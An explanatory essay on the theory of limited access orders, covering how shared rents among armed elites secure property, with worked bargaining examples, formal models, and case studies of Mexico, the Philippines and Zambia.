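# Limited access orders and elite bargains as the foundation of property security

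## What the theory says and the terms it uses

The theory of limited access orders is an account of how societies restrain violence and therefore of whose property is safe. Douglass North, an economist who shared the 1993 Nobel prize, developed it in the 2000s with the economic historian John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. It addresses the old question of why people who could seize property by force so often leave it alone.

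North, Wallis and Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that for most of recorded history, no government was strong enough to stop powerful people from seizing property by forbidding and punishing it, which is the usual explanation for why property is secure. Law bound a great lord only as far as other great lords were ready to enforce it. Powerful people held back because they had divided the valuable things among themselves: land, trade, offices, and the running of churches and courts. Each earned more from a share in peacetime than from fighting, and a violent seizure would put the whole division at risk.

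In this theory, property is secure mainly for the parties to the elite bargain. Everyone else has weaker property rights, and only about two dozen countries have moved beyond this arrangement.

### The vocabulary

In economics, a *rent* is income from an asset or activity above what its owner could earn from the next best use. In the book's example, a worker who would accept no less than $10 an hour is paid $15, so the rent is $5 an hour. Rulers can create rents by keeping competitors out. If a ruler allows only one merchant to trade across the border, part of the merchant's profit is a rent, and the merchant has a strong interest in keeping that ruler in power. Rents are hard to measure because nobody observes what the owner would have earned otherwise.

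The *dominant coalition* is the set of individuals and groups who are able to disrupt order and whose agreement with one another sustains the state. An *elite* is a person or group that shares power in this coalition. In medieval Europe, the coalition included kings, nobles and bishops. Birth does not determine membership, and even a slave in Rome could rise into the elite. Most members are traders, clergy, officials or others who do not carry arms, but North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, add that each needs ties to someone who commands fighters, in case civil war breaks out.

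*Institutions* are the rules of the game: written laws, customs, and shared beliefs about how other people will behave. A speed limit affects both how fast a driver goes and how fast that driver expects everyone else to go. Similar expectations help protect property, since a lord who leaves a neighbour's land alone does so partly because of what he thinks the other lords would do if he took it.

*Organisations* are particular groups of people who coordinate their actions towards goals they partly share. Companies are organisations, and so was the medieval manor, which combined farming, justice, schooling and worship under a lord. A modern company relies on courts to enforce its contracts, but a state has no higher court to rely on, so the coalition at its centre lasts only while its members gain by staying in. That coalition can enforce contracts for others and choose who gets this support.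 North and colleagues consider the right to form an organisation that the state will back one of the most valuable privileges an elite can have.

*Property security* is how likely an owner is to keep an asset and its income against seizure by the state or other powerful groups. Two owners in the same town may have very different degrees of it. In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues describe protection in limited access orders as relatively strong for elites and relatively weak for everyone else. They reason that an elite owner whose rights the state violates can threaten to leave the coalition, which needs the owner's support, while a peasant has no such threat because the coalition will survive without him. A promise to respect the peasant's land is therefore hard to believe, even if it is written into the constitution, so he invests less in the land than he otherwise would.

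Most people in limited access orders get some protection through a patron, a powerful person who shields clients in return for payments or support. How well a patron can protect them depends on the patron's place in the elite coalition, and in part on whether the patron's clients could hurt a rival's clients.

### Three social orders

North and colleagues argue that humans have lived under just three *social orders*, or ways of containing violence and deciding who may form organisations. The earliest was the *foraging order* of hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of roughly 25 to 50 people. They kept the peace through personal knowledge, having learned over years of dealing with one another who was dangerous and who would keep a promise. This cannot work in a group too large for everyone to know everyone, and permanent groups of more than several hundred people appeared only about ten thousand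 years ago.

The *limited access order* emerged with those larger societies, five to ten thousand years ago. It controls violence by reserving valuable activities and organisations for elites. The book also calls it the "natural state", because it regards this order as the normal way for a large society to deal with violence. What people may own, trade or found depends on who they are and whom they know. The book's examples include Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, Britain under the Tudors and Russia under Putin. These societies had very different laws and religions, but in all of them political power kept the best positions scarce, and the resulting rents were used to keep the powerful in line.

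In an *open access order* any citizen may form political and economic organisations, and the state controls all organised force. Britain is again an example, this time from the mid-nineteenth century. Rents still exist in an open access order. An inventor can earn a large rent from a new product, but newcomers are free to compete it away. Similarly, a governing party that abuses its control of the army or hands out monopolies faces opponents whom it cannot stop from organising. Property rights become impersonal, meaning that courts enforce them in the same way for every owner.

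The phrase "any citizen" doesn't specify who counts as a citizen. North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) give rough thresholds in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*. A society where 5 percent of the population has full rights is probably a limited access order, while one where a third or more has them can probably sustain open access through competition among those people alone. By this standard, a country can be an open access order while excluding most of its inhabitants, as the first ones did. At first, only some native-born men were citizens in those countries, and women were included in the early twentieth century.

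The papers of 2006 and 2007 put the number of open access orders at about two dozen. The book puts it at perhaps 25, with 15 percent of the world's population, and places the other 85 percent in limited access orders. These counts date from the 2000s and are strict, since in 2009 the authors thought that South Korea and Taiwan had not yet completed the move to open access. The book also counts 27 countries, with 13 percent of the world's people, that had incomes above $20,000 a head in 2000, excluding four oil producers. Because the two counts are close, the figure of 25 may reflect wealth as much as any direct measure of who can form an organisation.

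The book offers one direct but partial measure, the number of formal trade and business associations per million inhabitants in 164 countries. The richest group of countries had about 64 and the poorest had 2.8. This pattern would appear if the theory were right, but it would also appear if people simply founded more associations as they grew richer.

### Fragile, basic and mature

Limited access orders include nearly every state in history, so the category needs subdividing. According to the 2007 paper, average incomes among today's limited access orders differ by a factor of about twenty. The risks that owners face also vary. North and colleagues distinguish three types of limited access order by the organisations each can support.

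In a *fragile* limited access order, the state can barely sustain itself. The book gives Haiti as an example. Every faction in the coalition has its own access to armed force, and the division of assets closely follows the balance of that force. A bad harvest or a shift in prices may be enough to upset it. Because the coalition may not last, people cannot rely on its rules, and few private organisations survive. There is little law, and it tends to be simple. The book cites the Salic code of the early medieval Franks, which was largely a list of payments for offences. Stealing a castrated pig cost 15 solidi (gold coins), and killing a count cost 600. The payments gave families an alternative to revenge and varied with the victim's rank.

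A *basic* limited access order, such as Cuba in the paper's examples, has a durable state but hardly any durable organisations outside it. Anyone running a complex enterprise has to work through the state or the ruling party, so keeping the enterprise depends on connections there. This type improves on the fragile one by having settled rules for the moments when fighting is most likely, such as the succession of a leader, the setting of taxes or the division of conquered land.

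India and most of Latin America are examples of the *mature* type. Here elites can run companies and other organisations outside the state, although the state still decides which ones to approve and restricts competition. These private organisations help make property secure because they can retaliate against a government that breaks its word to them, and they have reason to defend the courts and the central bank against interference. An elite owner in a mature order therefore has firmer protection than the current leader's favour.

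Countries have no built-in tendency to move up this scale. The 2007 paper classes Germany in 1913 as a mature order, close to open access, but says it fell back towards the basic type under the Nazis, who forced independent organisations into the orbit of the state. It also describes Bolivia, Venezuela and Russia as regressing at the time of writing, because their governments were nationalising, controlling or outlawing previously independent organisations. It acknowledges that there are no sharp boundaries between the types, and the classification of many countries is debatable.

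### Why the theory starts with several armed groups

The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Many later theorists also treated it as a single person. The economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit" is a robber who settles in one territory and discovers that taxing the inhabitants every year pays better than taking everything they own once. North himself, in a 1981 book, had modelled the state as a monarch seeking to maximise revenue. In models like these, property is safe to the extent that a patient ruler profits from restraint.

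North, Wallis and Weingast reject this starting point, including North's own earlier version of it, because it assumes that one ruler already controls all the force in a society without explaining how the other armed people came to disarm. In most societies they never did. A king may be the strongest man in the country, but he is never stronger than all the other powerful men together, and he stays king only by leading a coalition that can beat its rivals. They therefore begin with several people who command fighters, none of whom dares to disarm first, and ask what could make the commanders' promises of peace believable.

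The different starting point changes the explanation of secure property. Olson's bandit spares his subjects' goods because he wants to tax them again. In the newer theory, a powerful man spares a rival's estate because the rival is armed or has armed friends, and because both would lose rents in a war. Monopolies and privileges, which in a single-ruler model are a way for the ruler to get rich, here also keep the peace by giving each armed group something to lose. Weber's monopoly of force does hold in open access orders, but as the outcome of a long political development.

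The theory depends heavily on there being more than one armed group, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote to the 2006 paper. They write that a leader who could be certain that no new rival would ever appear would do better to destroy his opponent, impose peace and collect all the gains himself. They answer that another specialist in violence always arises, but they state this as a fact and do not argue for it there. The restraint that the theory describes therefore depends on how force is spread through a society, and it would weaken wherever new rivals stopped appearing.

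### The main texts

A version of the argument was circulating by 2005. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Iraq's Natural State*, quotes its warning that for much of the world the realistic alternative to a limited access order is "a descent into the hell of disorder" rather than a society like France or the United States. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published the longer working paper in December 2006. Some details changed afterwards. The paper called the foraging order "primitive" and dated the first open access orders to the last three hundred years, whereas the book dates them to the beginning of the nineteenth century.

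The 2007 World Bank paper, written with the Bank's economist Steven Webb, applied the theory to development policy. It separates two tasks that aid agencies often treat as one. The first is raising a country's income per person from about $400 to $8,000, which happens within a limited access order. The second is raising it from $8,000 to $35,000, which, according to the paper, requires a change to open access. Most developing countries face the first task, but advice drawn from rich countries mostly concerns the second.

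*Violence and Social Orders* followed in 2009 and remains the fullest statement of the theory, with long historical chapters on subjects such as English land law. In the preface, the authors say that they offer a conceptual framework, not a formal model that would yield explicit tests, and that they use history to illustrate their ideas rather than prove them. They also published a short version that year, *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders*, in the *Journal of Democracy*.

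*In the Shadow of Violence* (2013), a volume of case studies edited by the same three and Webb, applies the framework to nine developing countries. Its introduction, *Limited Access Orders*, puts more weight on latent violence. In many societies, powerful organisations refrain from force in most years but occasionally find it useful, so a country can stay peaceful for a long time without anyone disarming.

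North and his co-authors present the theory as a radical break with earlier thinking about development. *Access orders and the 'new' new institutional economics of development* (Gray 2016) describes it as the latest reformulation of new institutional economics, the school North helped found, which explains economic performance by a society's rules and how well it enforces them. Both descriptions are partly right. North's earlier work already dealt with rules and believable promises, but the monarch in his 1981 account had no armed rivals inside the state to bargain with.

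## How shared rents keep armed elites from fighting

### Two armed leaders

North and colleagues tell a simple story in their 2006 paper to explain why armed people would leave one another's property alone. A population consists of many small groups, with no government or organised army. Everyone must be ready to defend what they own, but some people specialise in fighting. Two of these specialists live near each other. Each protects a few clients and poses the greatest danger to the other.

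Both leaders would be better off at peace, but they keep fighting because whoever disarms first gives the other a chance to kill him. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it, and the other side knows this. No court can punish either leader for breaking a promise, so a promise of peace is believable only if the leader who makes it would lose by breaking it.

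In the story's solution, both men stay armed but divide their world in two, and each recognises the other's control of the land, labour and trade in his part. Land yields more when nobody is burning crops or calling farmers away to fight, so each leader's income rises. The extra income is a rent, since a leader receives it only while he stays at peace. If the rent is large enough, each leader can see that the other would lose by attacking, and so can believe his promise not to. In the 2009 book, North and colleagues add that the two men deal with each other repeatedly. A surprise attack might pay this year, but it would cost the attacker the peacetime income of many later years.

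The leaders keep their weapons partly to deter each other and partly to intimidate their own clients. The deal is somewhat circular, because the rents make the peace believable but exist only while it lasts. Fear of a breakdown can therefore help cause one, since a leader who expects the peace to end soon has little future income to protect and more reason to strike first.

North and colleagues say in the book that too little evidence survives to trace how the first states of this kind formed, so they do not offer the story as history.

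### From two leaders to a coalition

A leader who controls half a territory still needs people with other skills to collect its surplus. In the earliest states, according to the book, priests and politicians gathered and redistributed output. The leaders also gain from more trade and specialised work, and they encourage both by handing out exclusive rights. Besides border trade, these rights can cover worship, teaching, courts and public offices. People who hold these rights would lose their rents if the coalition fell, so even those who never fight have reason to oppose a civil war.

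The leaders cannot keep adding members to the coalition indefinitely. North and colleagues describe three effects of enlarging it. A larger coalition is more likely to survive, although each new member adds less strength than the one before. The rents are divided among more members, so a place in the coalition is worth less. Each member's threat to leave also matters less, because the coalition can more easily manage without him. Beyond some size, each member's share of the rents is too small to keep certain groups loyal, and they defect.

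The same limit applies to economic growth. If a leader lets more people trade, output will probably rise, but the newcomers will also compete away the privileges that keep existing members loyal.

### Why elite property is safer than everyone else's

An elite owner's threat to leave the coalition protects him better when many other members hold the same privilege. In medieval England, every major lord had the right to hold a court on his own manor. North and colleagues point out that the lords therefore shared an interest in defending these courts, sometimes against the king. Even shared rights can disappear when one faction grows stronger, because the coalition may have to buy that faction's loyalty with someone else's assets.

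*Governance and Violence* (Wallis 2017), a background paper for the World Bank, argues that elite owners can also gain from openly unfair courts. Suppose two members of the elite start a business, and one cannot observe how hard the other works. The working partner can give the other a signed note promising to pay $50,000 on demand. He then works properly to avoid paying, and the other partner does not want to demand the money as long as the business is worth more to him than $50,000. The arrangement requires a court that will enforce the note.

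In Wallis's example, the court always rules for the more powerful person, so notes are useful only when the weaker partner gives one to the stronger. Even so, six people of different rank can make 15 such agreements, one for each pair. Without a court, they could make none and would have to rely on partnerships that both sides always wanted to continue. If the six split into two warring groups of three, and each group's court served only its own members, only six agreements would remain possible. Peace among elites therefore affects what they can do with their property as well as whether they keep it.

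People outside the elite often protect what they own by hiding it. The political scientist James Scott called their methods "weapons of the weak". Peasants work slowly or feign incompetence, so that a lord cannot tell how hard they are working or how much the land could yield. This keeps some of the harvest from the lord, but it wastes effort and makes poorer use of the land. What ordinary people receive from the elite may also depend on their loyalty. For example, North and colleagues describe officials selling public water below cost in return for votes.

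The contrast between elites and everyone else is probably too sharp. In *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) object that ordinary producers in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town communities and village communities from the eleventh century on. Many had their own courts and did not depend on a ruler's support. Their members used strikes, boycotts and embargoes against lords who demanded too much, and towns bargained over taxes. The towns of Italy and the Low Countries were especially independent between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries.

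These cases support the idea that owners are safer when they can hurt the powerful, but they are evidence against the claim that only elites can do so. North and colleagues could reply that a town strong enough to resist a count had joined the elite. But if anyone who can defend his property is elite for that reason, then elite property is safer by definition.

### How much each side must receive

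The two leaders need not be equally strong. North and colleagues note that even a leader who would win everything is often worse off than if he had not fought. A short calculation makes this more exact. Suppose the leaders choose once between dividing the rents and fighting, and the winner of a war takes whatever is left. A side prefers peace if

its share ≥ (its chance of winning × rents left after war) − its cost of fighting.

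In a hypothetical country, two armed elites share rents worth 100. War would destroy 30 percent of the rents, and fighting would cost each side 5. At even odds, each side can expect 0.5 × 70 − 5 = 30 from fighting, so it needs at least that much to stay at peace. Together they need 60, and they can divide the other 40 in any way without causing a war. If the odds are 95 to 5, the strong side needs at least 61.5. The weak side would lose 1.5 on average by fighting, so it has no reason to fight even if it receives nothing.

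| Odds of winning | Stronger side needs | Weaker side needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 to 20 | 51 | 9 | 40 |
| 95 to 5 | 61.5 | 0 | 38.5 |

Whatever each side's chance of winning, some peaceful division is better for both than war, because peace saves the 30 that war would destroy and the 10 that the two sides would spend on it. Lopsided power therefore need not cause war, but once the weak side's chance of winning falls below about 7 percent, it can no longer get anything by threatening to fight. The strong side may still leave it some property, perhaps because it is useful as a tenant or a trader, but it can also take everything without a battle. Peace between two groups is thus poor evidence that the weaker one's property is secure.

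War becomes likely when the division of rents stops matching the balance of power. If custom gives each side 50 and the odds have moved to 95 to 5, the strong side will fight unless it receives at least 11.5 more. North and colleagues use the term *double balance* for the requirement that economic privileges match the capacity for violence. In their 2007 paper, they say that any shock to that capacity can force the coalition to renegotiate, and that members sometimes fail to agree. The calculation leaves out such failures because it assumes that both sides know the odds and that the odds stay fixed, though new weapons can change them.

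The chance of winning also depends on more than the number of soldiers. Wallis stresses that elites have several kinds of social power, and that the organisations and allies backing each person matter in a conflict. A bishop with no troops may have a strong claim if many armed men would defend him.

A more complex economy can make peace easier, because war interrupts more production when people depend on distant suppliers. If war destroyed 50 percent of the rents in the example, each side would need only 20 to accept peace at even odds, and 60 would be left to bargain over. *The Violence Trap* (Cox, North and Weingast 2019) argues that countries can usually make reforms that reduce the risk of seizure by the state only after their economies have become fairly specialised and integrated. But economies usually reach that point only where such reforms are already in place.

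### A winner with no future rivals

The one-time calculation is of little use for a leader who is certain to win and would then collect all the rents for years. North and colleagues concede in a footnote that such a leader should fight if no new rival could ever appear. The following example, again with invented numbers, tests that claim.

The rents are 100 a year, and in peace each leader receives half. Leaders value income a year away at 0.9 of income today, income two years away at 0.81, and so on. With this *discount factor* of 0.9, 50 a year forever is worth 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500. One leader is certain to win a war, at a one-off cost of 200. If nobody ever displaces him, victory is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) − 200 = 800, so he prefers war to an equal division.

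Now suppose that in each later year there is a chance *q* that a new rival displaces him permanently. Victory is then worth

100 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*)) − 200.

With a yearly risk of 10 percent, this comes to about 326, below the 500 he would get from peace. He would fight only if the yearly risk were below about 4.8 percent. If victory cost 100 instead of 200, that threshold would rise to about 7.4 percent.

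Few data exist to judge whether such risks are realistic. The blogger Pratt quotes figures from a paper by Cox, North and Weingast on the median time between violent changes of regime: 7 years in the poorest half of the world's countries, 12.5 in the richest developing countries, and 60 in the richest tenth of all countries. If the risk were the same every year, these medians would imply yearly risks of about 9, 5.4 and 1.2 percent. A risk of 10 percent is therefore plausible for a ruler in a poor country. But the figures cover rulers of every kind, and one who had just destroyed his only serious opponent might be much safer than most.

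The example also assumes that leaders who share power face no risk from newcomers. If they faced the same 10 percent risk as a lone winner, peace would be worth only about 263, and war would again be the better choice at 326. Peace would be better only if the partners' risk were below about 5.9 percent. The threat of new rivals therefore deters a sure winner from fighting only if sharing power makes him safer from them. North and colleagues seem to recognise this, because in their footnote they also require the partners to be strong enough together to keep new specialists in violence from arising. They do not explain there why two suspicious leaders in an alliance would manage this better than a single victor.

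Their claim that the sure winner should fight holds if the alternative is an equal division, but the weaker leader could offer more. Even with no future rivals, the strong leader would value 80 a year under peace as much as victory. The weaker leader could then keep at most 20 a year, and only because conquering him costs 200. If that cost fell to 50, he could keep at most 5 a year. His property is secure only to the extent that it is expensive to take, and AI could affect his security by changing either that expense or the risk from later rivals.

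### What a formal model adds

North and colleagues never put their argument into equations, but the three critics who wrote about the guilds did so in a companion paper. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) models a society made up of producers, who cannot fight, and a fixed number of equally capable violence specialists. Each specialist either joins the elite coalition or stays outside it as a warlord. The warlords represent figures such as guerrilla leaders, militia commanders and independent clan chiefs.

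Events in the model happen in three steps:

1. The specialists choose sides. If there are *e* elite members and *w* warlords, the elite controls a share of output equal to θ*e*^*m* / (θ*e*^*m* + *w*^*m*). Here θ is the elite's advantage from working together, which is at least 1, and *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the size of a group matters.
2. The elite sets a tax on the output it controls. Warlords take all the output they control, because they cannot count on still controlling it later.
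3. The producers decide how hard to work, knowing how much they will lose. A 1 percent increase in effort raises output by α percent, where α is between 0 and 1.

The best tax rate for the elite is 1 − α. When α is high, output falls steeply if producers work less, so a high tax rate would reduce the elite's own income. Specialists then move between the elite and warlordism until both pay equally well. This happens when the number of elite members per warlord is ((1 − α)θ)^(1/(1 − *m*)).

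The table works out three cases from these formulas, with θ = 3 and *m* = 0.5 as illustrative values.

| α | Elite tax rate | Elite members per warlord | Share of output the elite controls | Total share taken from producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 82% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 | 69% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 47% | 57% |

A tax cut reduces producers' total losses by less than the cut itself. When the rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, the total share that producers lose falls only from 59 to 48 percent, because elite membership pays less and more specialists become warlords. At a tax of 10 percent, warlords outnumber elite members by about eleven to one, and producers lose almost as much as they did under the highest tax. Better cooperation within the elite, represented by a rise in θ from 3 to 5, reduces the total loss at the 10 percent tax from 57 to about 36 percent.

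Van Besouw and colleagues conclude that producers do comparatively well only when output responds strongly to effort, the elite cooperates well, and group size matters little enough for a small coalition to control most of the output. They suggest more tentatively that concentrated mineral deposits make group size matter more, which could help explain why mineral wealth has done so little for some African countries. They expect warlords to be a permanent presence in nearly all limited access orders rather than a sign of temporary breakdown.

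The model departs from the verbal theory of North and colleagues, who largely assume that a violence specialist wants to be in the coalition. In the model, he joins only if he gains by it, and he often gains more by staying out and plundering. North and colleagues also argue that members gain by keeping the coalition small. Van Besouw and colleagues find that this depends on *m*. In their example with 50 specialists, members would prefer a smaller coalition when *m* is 0.3 and a larger one when it is 0.7. They could not keep the larger one together, because the warlords outside it would earn more than the members.

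The story of the two leaders and the model differ most on the effect of prosperity. In the story, a higher yield from peace gives both leaders more to lose, which strengthens the deal. In the model, a general improvement in technology raises the incomes of elite members and warlords equally, so the balance between them does not change.

That result follows largely from what the model leaves out. Van Besouw and colleagues assume that open violence and mere threats have the same effect on production, so fighting does not cause the extra destruction that the two leaders fear. The basic model also assumes that elite members respect one another's privileges, which is what the two-leader story is meant to explain. When they let members compete for the tax revenue at a cost to themselves, the coalition shrinks. The model is therefore better evidence about who would join a working coalition than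 about why its members keep the peace. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that warlords take everything. A warlord who expected to hold his valley for ten years would have some reason to tax it lightly, as the elite does.

In their paper on guilds and towns, van Bavel and colleagues use the same model to ask what happens when producers can shield part of their output from both elites and warlords. Production and producers' welfare rise. The incomes of elites and warlords also rise at first, because the larger output more than makes up for the part they can no longer reach. As the protected share grows further, their incomes fall toward zero. An armed elite could therefore profit from allowing ordinary people some secure property, but would lose by allowing them full security.

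## Why removing rents can bring violence back

North and colleagues argue that rulers of limited access orders deliberately create privileges, such as monopolies and rigged licences, to keep armed groups peaceful. Economists usually treat these privileges as waste, the product of *rent-seeking* by interest groups that spend money lobbying for them. But a reformer who abolishes them may also remove the armed groups' reason not to fight.

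### How rulers create rents

The 2007 World Bank paper lists the usual sources of rents today as state-controlled industries, obstructive business licensing and patron-client networks. Each gives some people a stake in the regime.

A monopolist, like the border merchant described earlier, could lose the privilege if the government fell. Licences spread such privileges across many businesses, and an official can withdraw a disloyal holder's licence without disturbing the others. State firms supply jobs and contracts that faction leaders can pass on to their followers. Holders of reserved offices collect bribes as well as salaries. In India, according to North and colleagues, officials often sell ration cards meant for the poor. Many courts in limited access orders have so much red tape that bribes use up nearly the full value of a case. Officials who live on such payments lose that income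 if they lose their posts.

Land grants were especially important in medieval Europe, but they carried a risk for the king. The most powerful lords typically held the largest and best estates, and they used the income to pay their armed followers. A king could confiscate a rebel's land, but until he succeeded, the rebel could still use the income from it to fund the rebellion.

Rents that don't match the capacity for violence can provoke a fight. *History in the Shadow of Violence* (Hall, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, uses Edward II of England as an example of royal favouritism. Edward made his favourite, Piers Gaveston, Earl of Cornwall. Gaveston had fewer armed men than the group of barons who killed him in 1312.

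### Which rents keep the peace

Competition gradually reduces an inventor's rent, while a rent from closed entry lasts as long as the state protects it. Neither kind necessarily prevents violence, because a rent holds the coalition together only if its owner could disrupt order and would lose the income by doing so.

Suppose a barbers' guild has the exclusive right to cut hair in the capital, and a militia commander has the exclusive right to collect tolls at a border post. Both earn rents because no one else may compete with them. Abolishing the guild's privilege would probably cause only complaints, whereas the commander might fight to keep his. But his tolls would give him little reason to keep the peace if he could still collect them after a coup.

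One business can earn several kinds of rent. Mexico sold its state telephone company to private investors in 1990 and shielded it from long-distance competition for several years. North and colleagues describe this privatisation as a tool of limited access orders. A new technology creates new income, so a government can bring more people into the coalition without taking anything from existing members.

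### What imported reforms can do

Aid agencies often draw on the example of rich countries to recommend competitive markets, private ownership and multi-party elections. North and colleagues argue that these reforms can threaten order. Competition lowers the profits of protected firms. Privatisation can take jobs and contracts away from the factions that control a state company. An election can transfer all the government's rents to the opposition in a day. They add that many people who pay for these privileges hesitate to support reform because they fear disorder more than exploitation.

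The earlier example of two armed elites helps show when reform is dangerous. The two sides split rents of 100 equally and have even odds in a war, which would destroy 30 percent of the rents and cost each side 5. The table compares three hypothetical reforms.

| Reform | Each side's income in peace | Expected gain from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | Peace |
| Competition permanently halves all rents | 25 | 12.5 | Peace |
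| Competition halves all rents, but the winner of a war could restore them | 25 | 30 | War |
| One side loses most of its privileges | 15 for the loser, 50 for the other | 17.75 | The loser fights |

A permanent cut in all rents doesn't cause a war here, because it also reduces what the winner would get. War becomes a risk when force could restore the old privileges, a possibility Hall also raises, or when the reform hurts one armed group much more than another.

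Compensation could solve the lopsided case, since the favoured side would have to hand over only 2.75 of its 50. When a war could restore the privileges, the two sides together need 60 but have only 50 to share. The government could make up the difference by taxing the extra output that competition brings, but the armed groups would have to believe that the government would keep paying them once their privileges were gone.

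Elections can also lead to violence when incumbents stand to lose their rents. In an interview on the Governance Podcast, Weingast recalls presenting the theory at the World Bank shortly before Kenya's election of December 2007. When someone objected that Kenya was already an open access order, North replied, "Just wait, this won't last." In Weingast's account, the governing party saw that it was losing and refused to leave, partly because its leaders were using state property for their own benefit. More than a thousand people died in the violence that followed. The incumbents feared that the opposition would take over their rents, not that the rents would be abolished.

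Weingast's other example is Chile, where landowners supported the 1973 coup after an elected government threatened to take their land. He concludes that successful democracies limit what an election winner can take from the losers.

An imported reform can lead to violence, but elites can also adopt the new institution and use it for themselves. For example, North and colleagues cite a 1992 study that found that central banks' legal independence helped explain low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. They suggest that developing countries lacked independent private organisations to defend the banks against the government.

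### Three countries

*In the Shadow of Violence* claims only that such reforms sometimes make violence worse. In the closing chapter, *Lessons*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2012) say that they mainly want to help places like the Democratic Republic of Congo become more like Mexico or Zambia, which had both gone through major economic reforms.

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Diaz-Cayeros's *Entrenched Insiders* describes an order in which monopolistic firms and unions dominated the economy and oil income protected the ruling coalition from public pressure. In the late twentieth century, the government sold state companies, opened trade and deregulated. Growth remained mediocre, and the insiders kept enough power to block a move to open access. These reforms are therefore a poor test of what happens when rents disappear.

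Political competition may have done more to upset the old arrangements. In *Violencia y régimen político en México*, Romero Vadillo (2016) argues that the PRI had contained violence through pacts that gave each member of the coalition its own source of rents. These controls weakened when the party lost its monopoly on power, which he thinks partly explains Mexico's later crisis of violence.

The timing only partly supports him. Recorded homicides fell from about 10,700 in 2000, when the PRI lost the presidency, to about 8,900 in 2007, then rose to about 27,000 in 2011. In December 2006 a new president, Felipe Calderón, began sending some 25,000 soldiers and federal police against drug-trafficking groups, which intensified the fighting between gangs. The traffickers had also grown stronger from a larger domestic drug market and from extortion. The end of the old pacts may have left the state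 less able to restrain them, but it was not the only cause of the rise in homicides.

Gabriella Montinola's chapter *Change and Continuity in a Limited Access Order* (2012) describes the Philippines as having had features of both fragile and basic orders since independence in 1946. Ferdinand Marcos, elected president in 1965, declared martial law in 1972. According to *Cronyism, Oligarchy and Governance in the Philippines* (2022), he spoke against oligarchs and liberalised parts of the economy, while business leaders close to him displaced some of the old elite. The economy collapsed in the early 1980s, and in 1986 mass protests and a revolt by part of the army drove him out.

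The Marcos years resemble the lopsided reform in the table, since some elites lost their privileges to others. Marcos's fall is weak evidence about whether opening markets is dangerous, because he had concentrated power and many of the best privileges in a smaller group.

Later reforms in the Philippines give a better test. The Asia Foundation's *Built on Dreams, Grounded in Reality* (2011) describes five successful ones, which brought competition into telecommunications, aviation and shipping, privatised the water service and produced a new property rights law. The country had several coup attempts and long-running insurgencies after 1986, but it kept holding regular elections. Governments could evidently remove some valuable privileges without destroying the wider political order.

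Copper was Zambia's main source of rents. The government took control of the mines around 1970, and the mines supported a large network of state jobs under a single ruling party. Production and prices then fell. Income per person halved between 1965 and 2000. The ruling party gave up power after losing an election in 1991, and its successor had sold most of the mines by 2000. A few soldiers attempted a coup in 1997, but loyal troops defeated them within hours.

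The country lost much of its rent income, held a competitive election and privatised its main industry without a civil war. This counts against any general rule that shrinking rents bring violence. The case is consistent with the table, because falling copper income also left less for a rebel to capture.

In the book's nine cases, North and colleagues find that agreements to share rents began between particular people and sometimes became rules. Control of violence, the credibility of law and the durability of organisations often changed at different speeds, or even in opposite directions. A country may therefore be ready for one reform but not another.

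### The violence trap

*The Violence Trap* uses the danger of reform to explain why poor countries stay poor. When a government restricts competition to create rents for armed groups, it also stops the economy from becoming more complex. Later wars therefore do less economic damage than they would in a complex economy, and profits are easier to seize. A rebel can take over a mine more easily than a network of engineering firms that depend on one another.

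Hall gives several reasons why elites find it hard to adjust the division of rents in time when the balance of power shifts. Rents often belong to particular people, who cannot transfer them. A newly powerful group may have no recognised organisation to bargain for it. Elites also secure their deals through marriages and joint businesses, which they cannot easily rearrange. If war follows, the winner inherits the same simple economy and need to buy off armed groups. Cox and colleagues argue that the winner's best response is therefore another limited access order.

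Their data on how long regimes last cover 697 regimes in 162 countries since 1840. The table, which Hall reproduces, gives durations in years.

| Countries by income per person | A quarter lasted no longer than | Median | A quarter lasted at least | A tenth lasted at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 8 | 24 | 50 |
| Poorest half | 2 | 7 | 17 | 34 |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 4 | 12.5 | 45.5 | 71 |
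| Richest tenth | 34 | 60 | 88 | 131 |

In the poorest half of countries, a new regime has less than a one-in-four chance of outlasting a twenty-year project started under it. Kling points out in *Barry Weingast on Violence* that a violent change of regime can also change property rules. People then have less reason to invest for the long term and more reason to seek wealth by controlling the government.

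Regimes also seem less likely to fall as they age. Half the regimes in poor countries that reached seven years lasted at least ten more, whereas if the yearly risk were constant, half would have fallen within seven more. This may be because rulers become more secure, or because the regimes that survive tend to be in safer countries.

Cox and colleagues describe violent turnover as occurring once every eight years for the median regime. This median is taken across regimes rather than countries, so it doesn't show how often a typical country has a violent change. If one country has a single regime for a century and another has ten regimes of ten years each, the median regime lasts ten years, although one of the two countries had no turnover. Their data contain only about 4.3 regimes per country, so unstable countries contribute many of the short ones.

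The measure also misses much violence because it counts only violent changes of regime. Mexico, for example, had no such change while its homicides tripled.

To test their explanation, Cox and colleagues compared coups with an index of economic complexity, which is high for countries that export many products that few others can make. More complex economies had far fewer coups, after allowing for income and democracy. Because coups could keep an economy simple, the researchers also estimated each country's complexity from the average among its neighbours. The result was similar. This makes reverse causation less likely, but neighbours with complex economies might also discourage coups in other ways, for example through diplomatic pressure.

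*When to Expect a Coup D'État* tests 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Across more than three million versions of the statistical model, slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as causes. All three fit the idea of a trap, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as public anger during a recession. Neither study directly tests whether removing rents causes violence.

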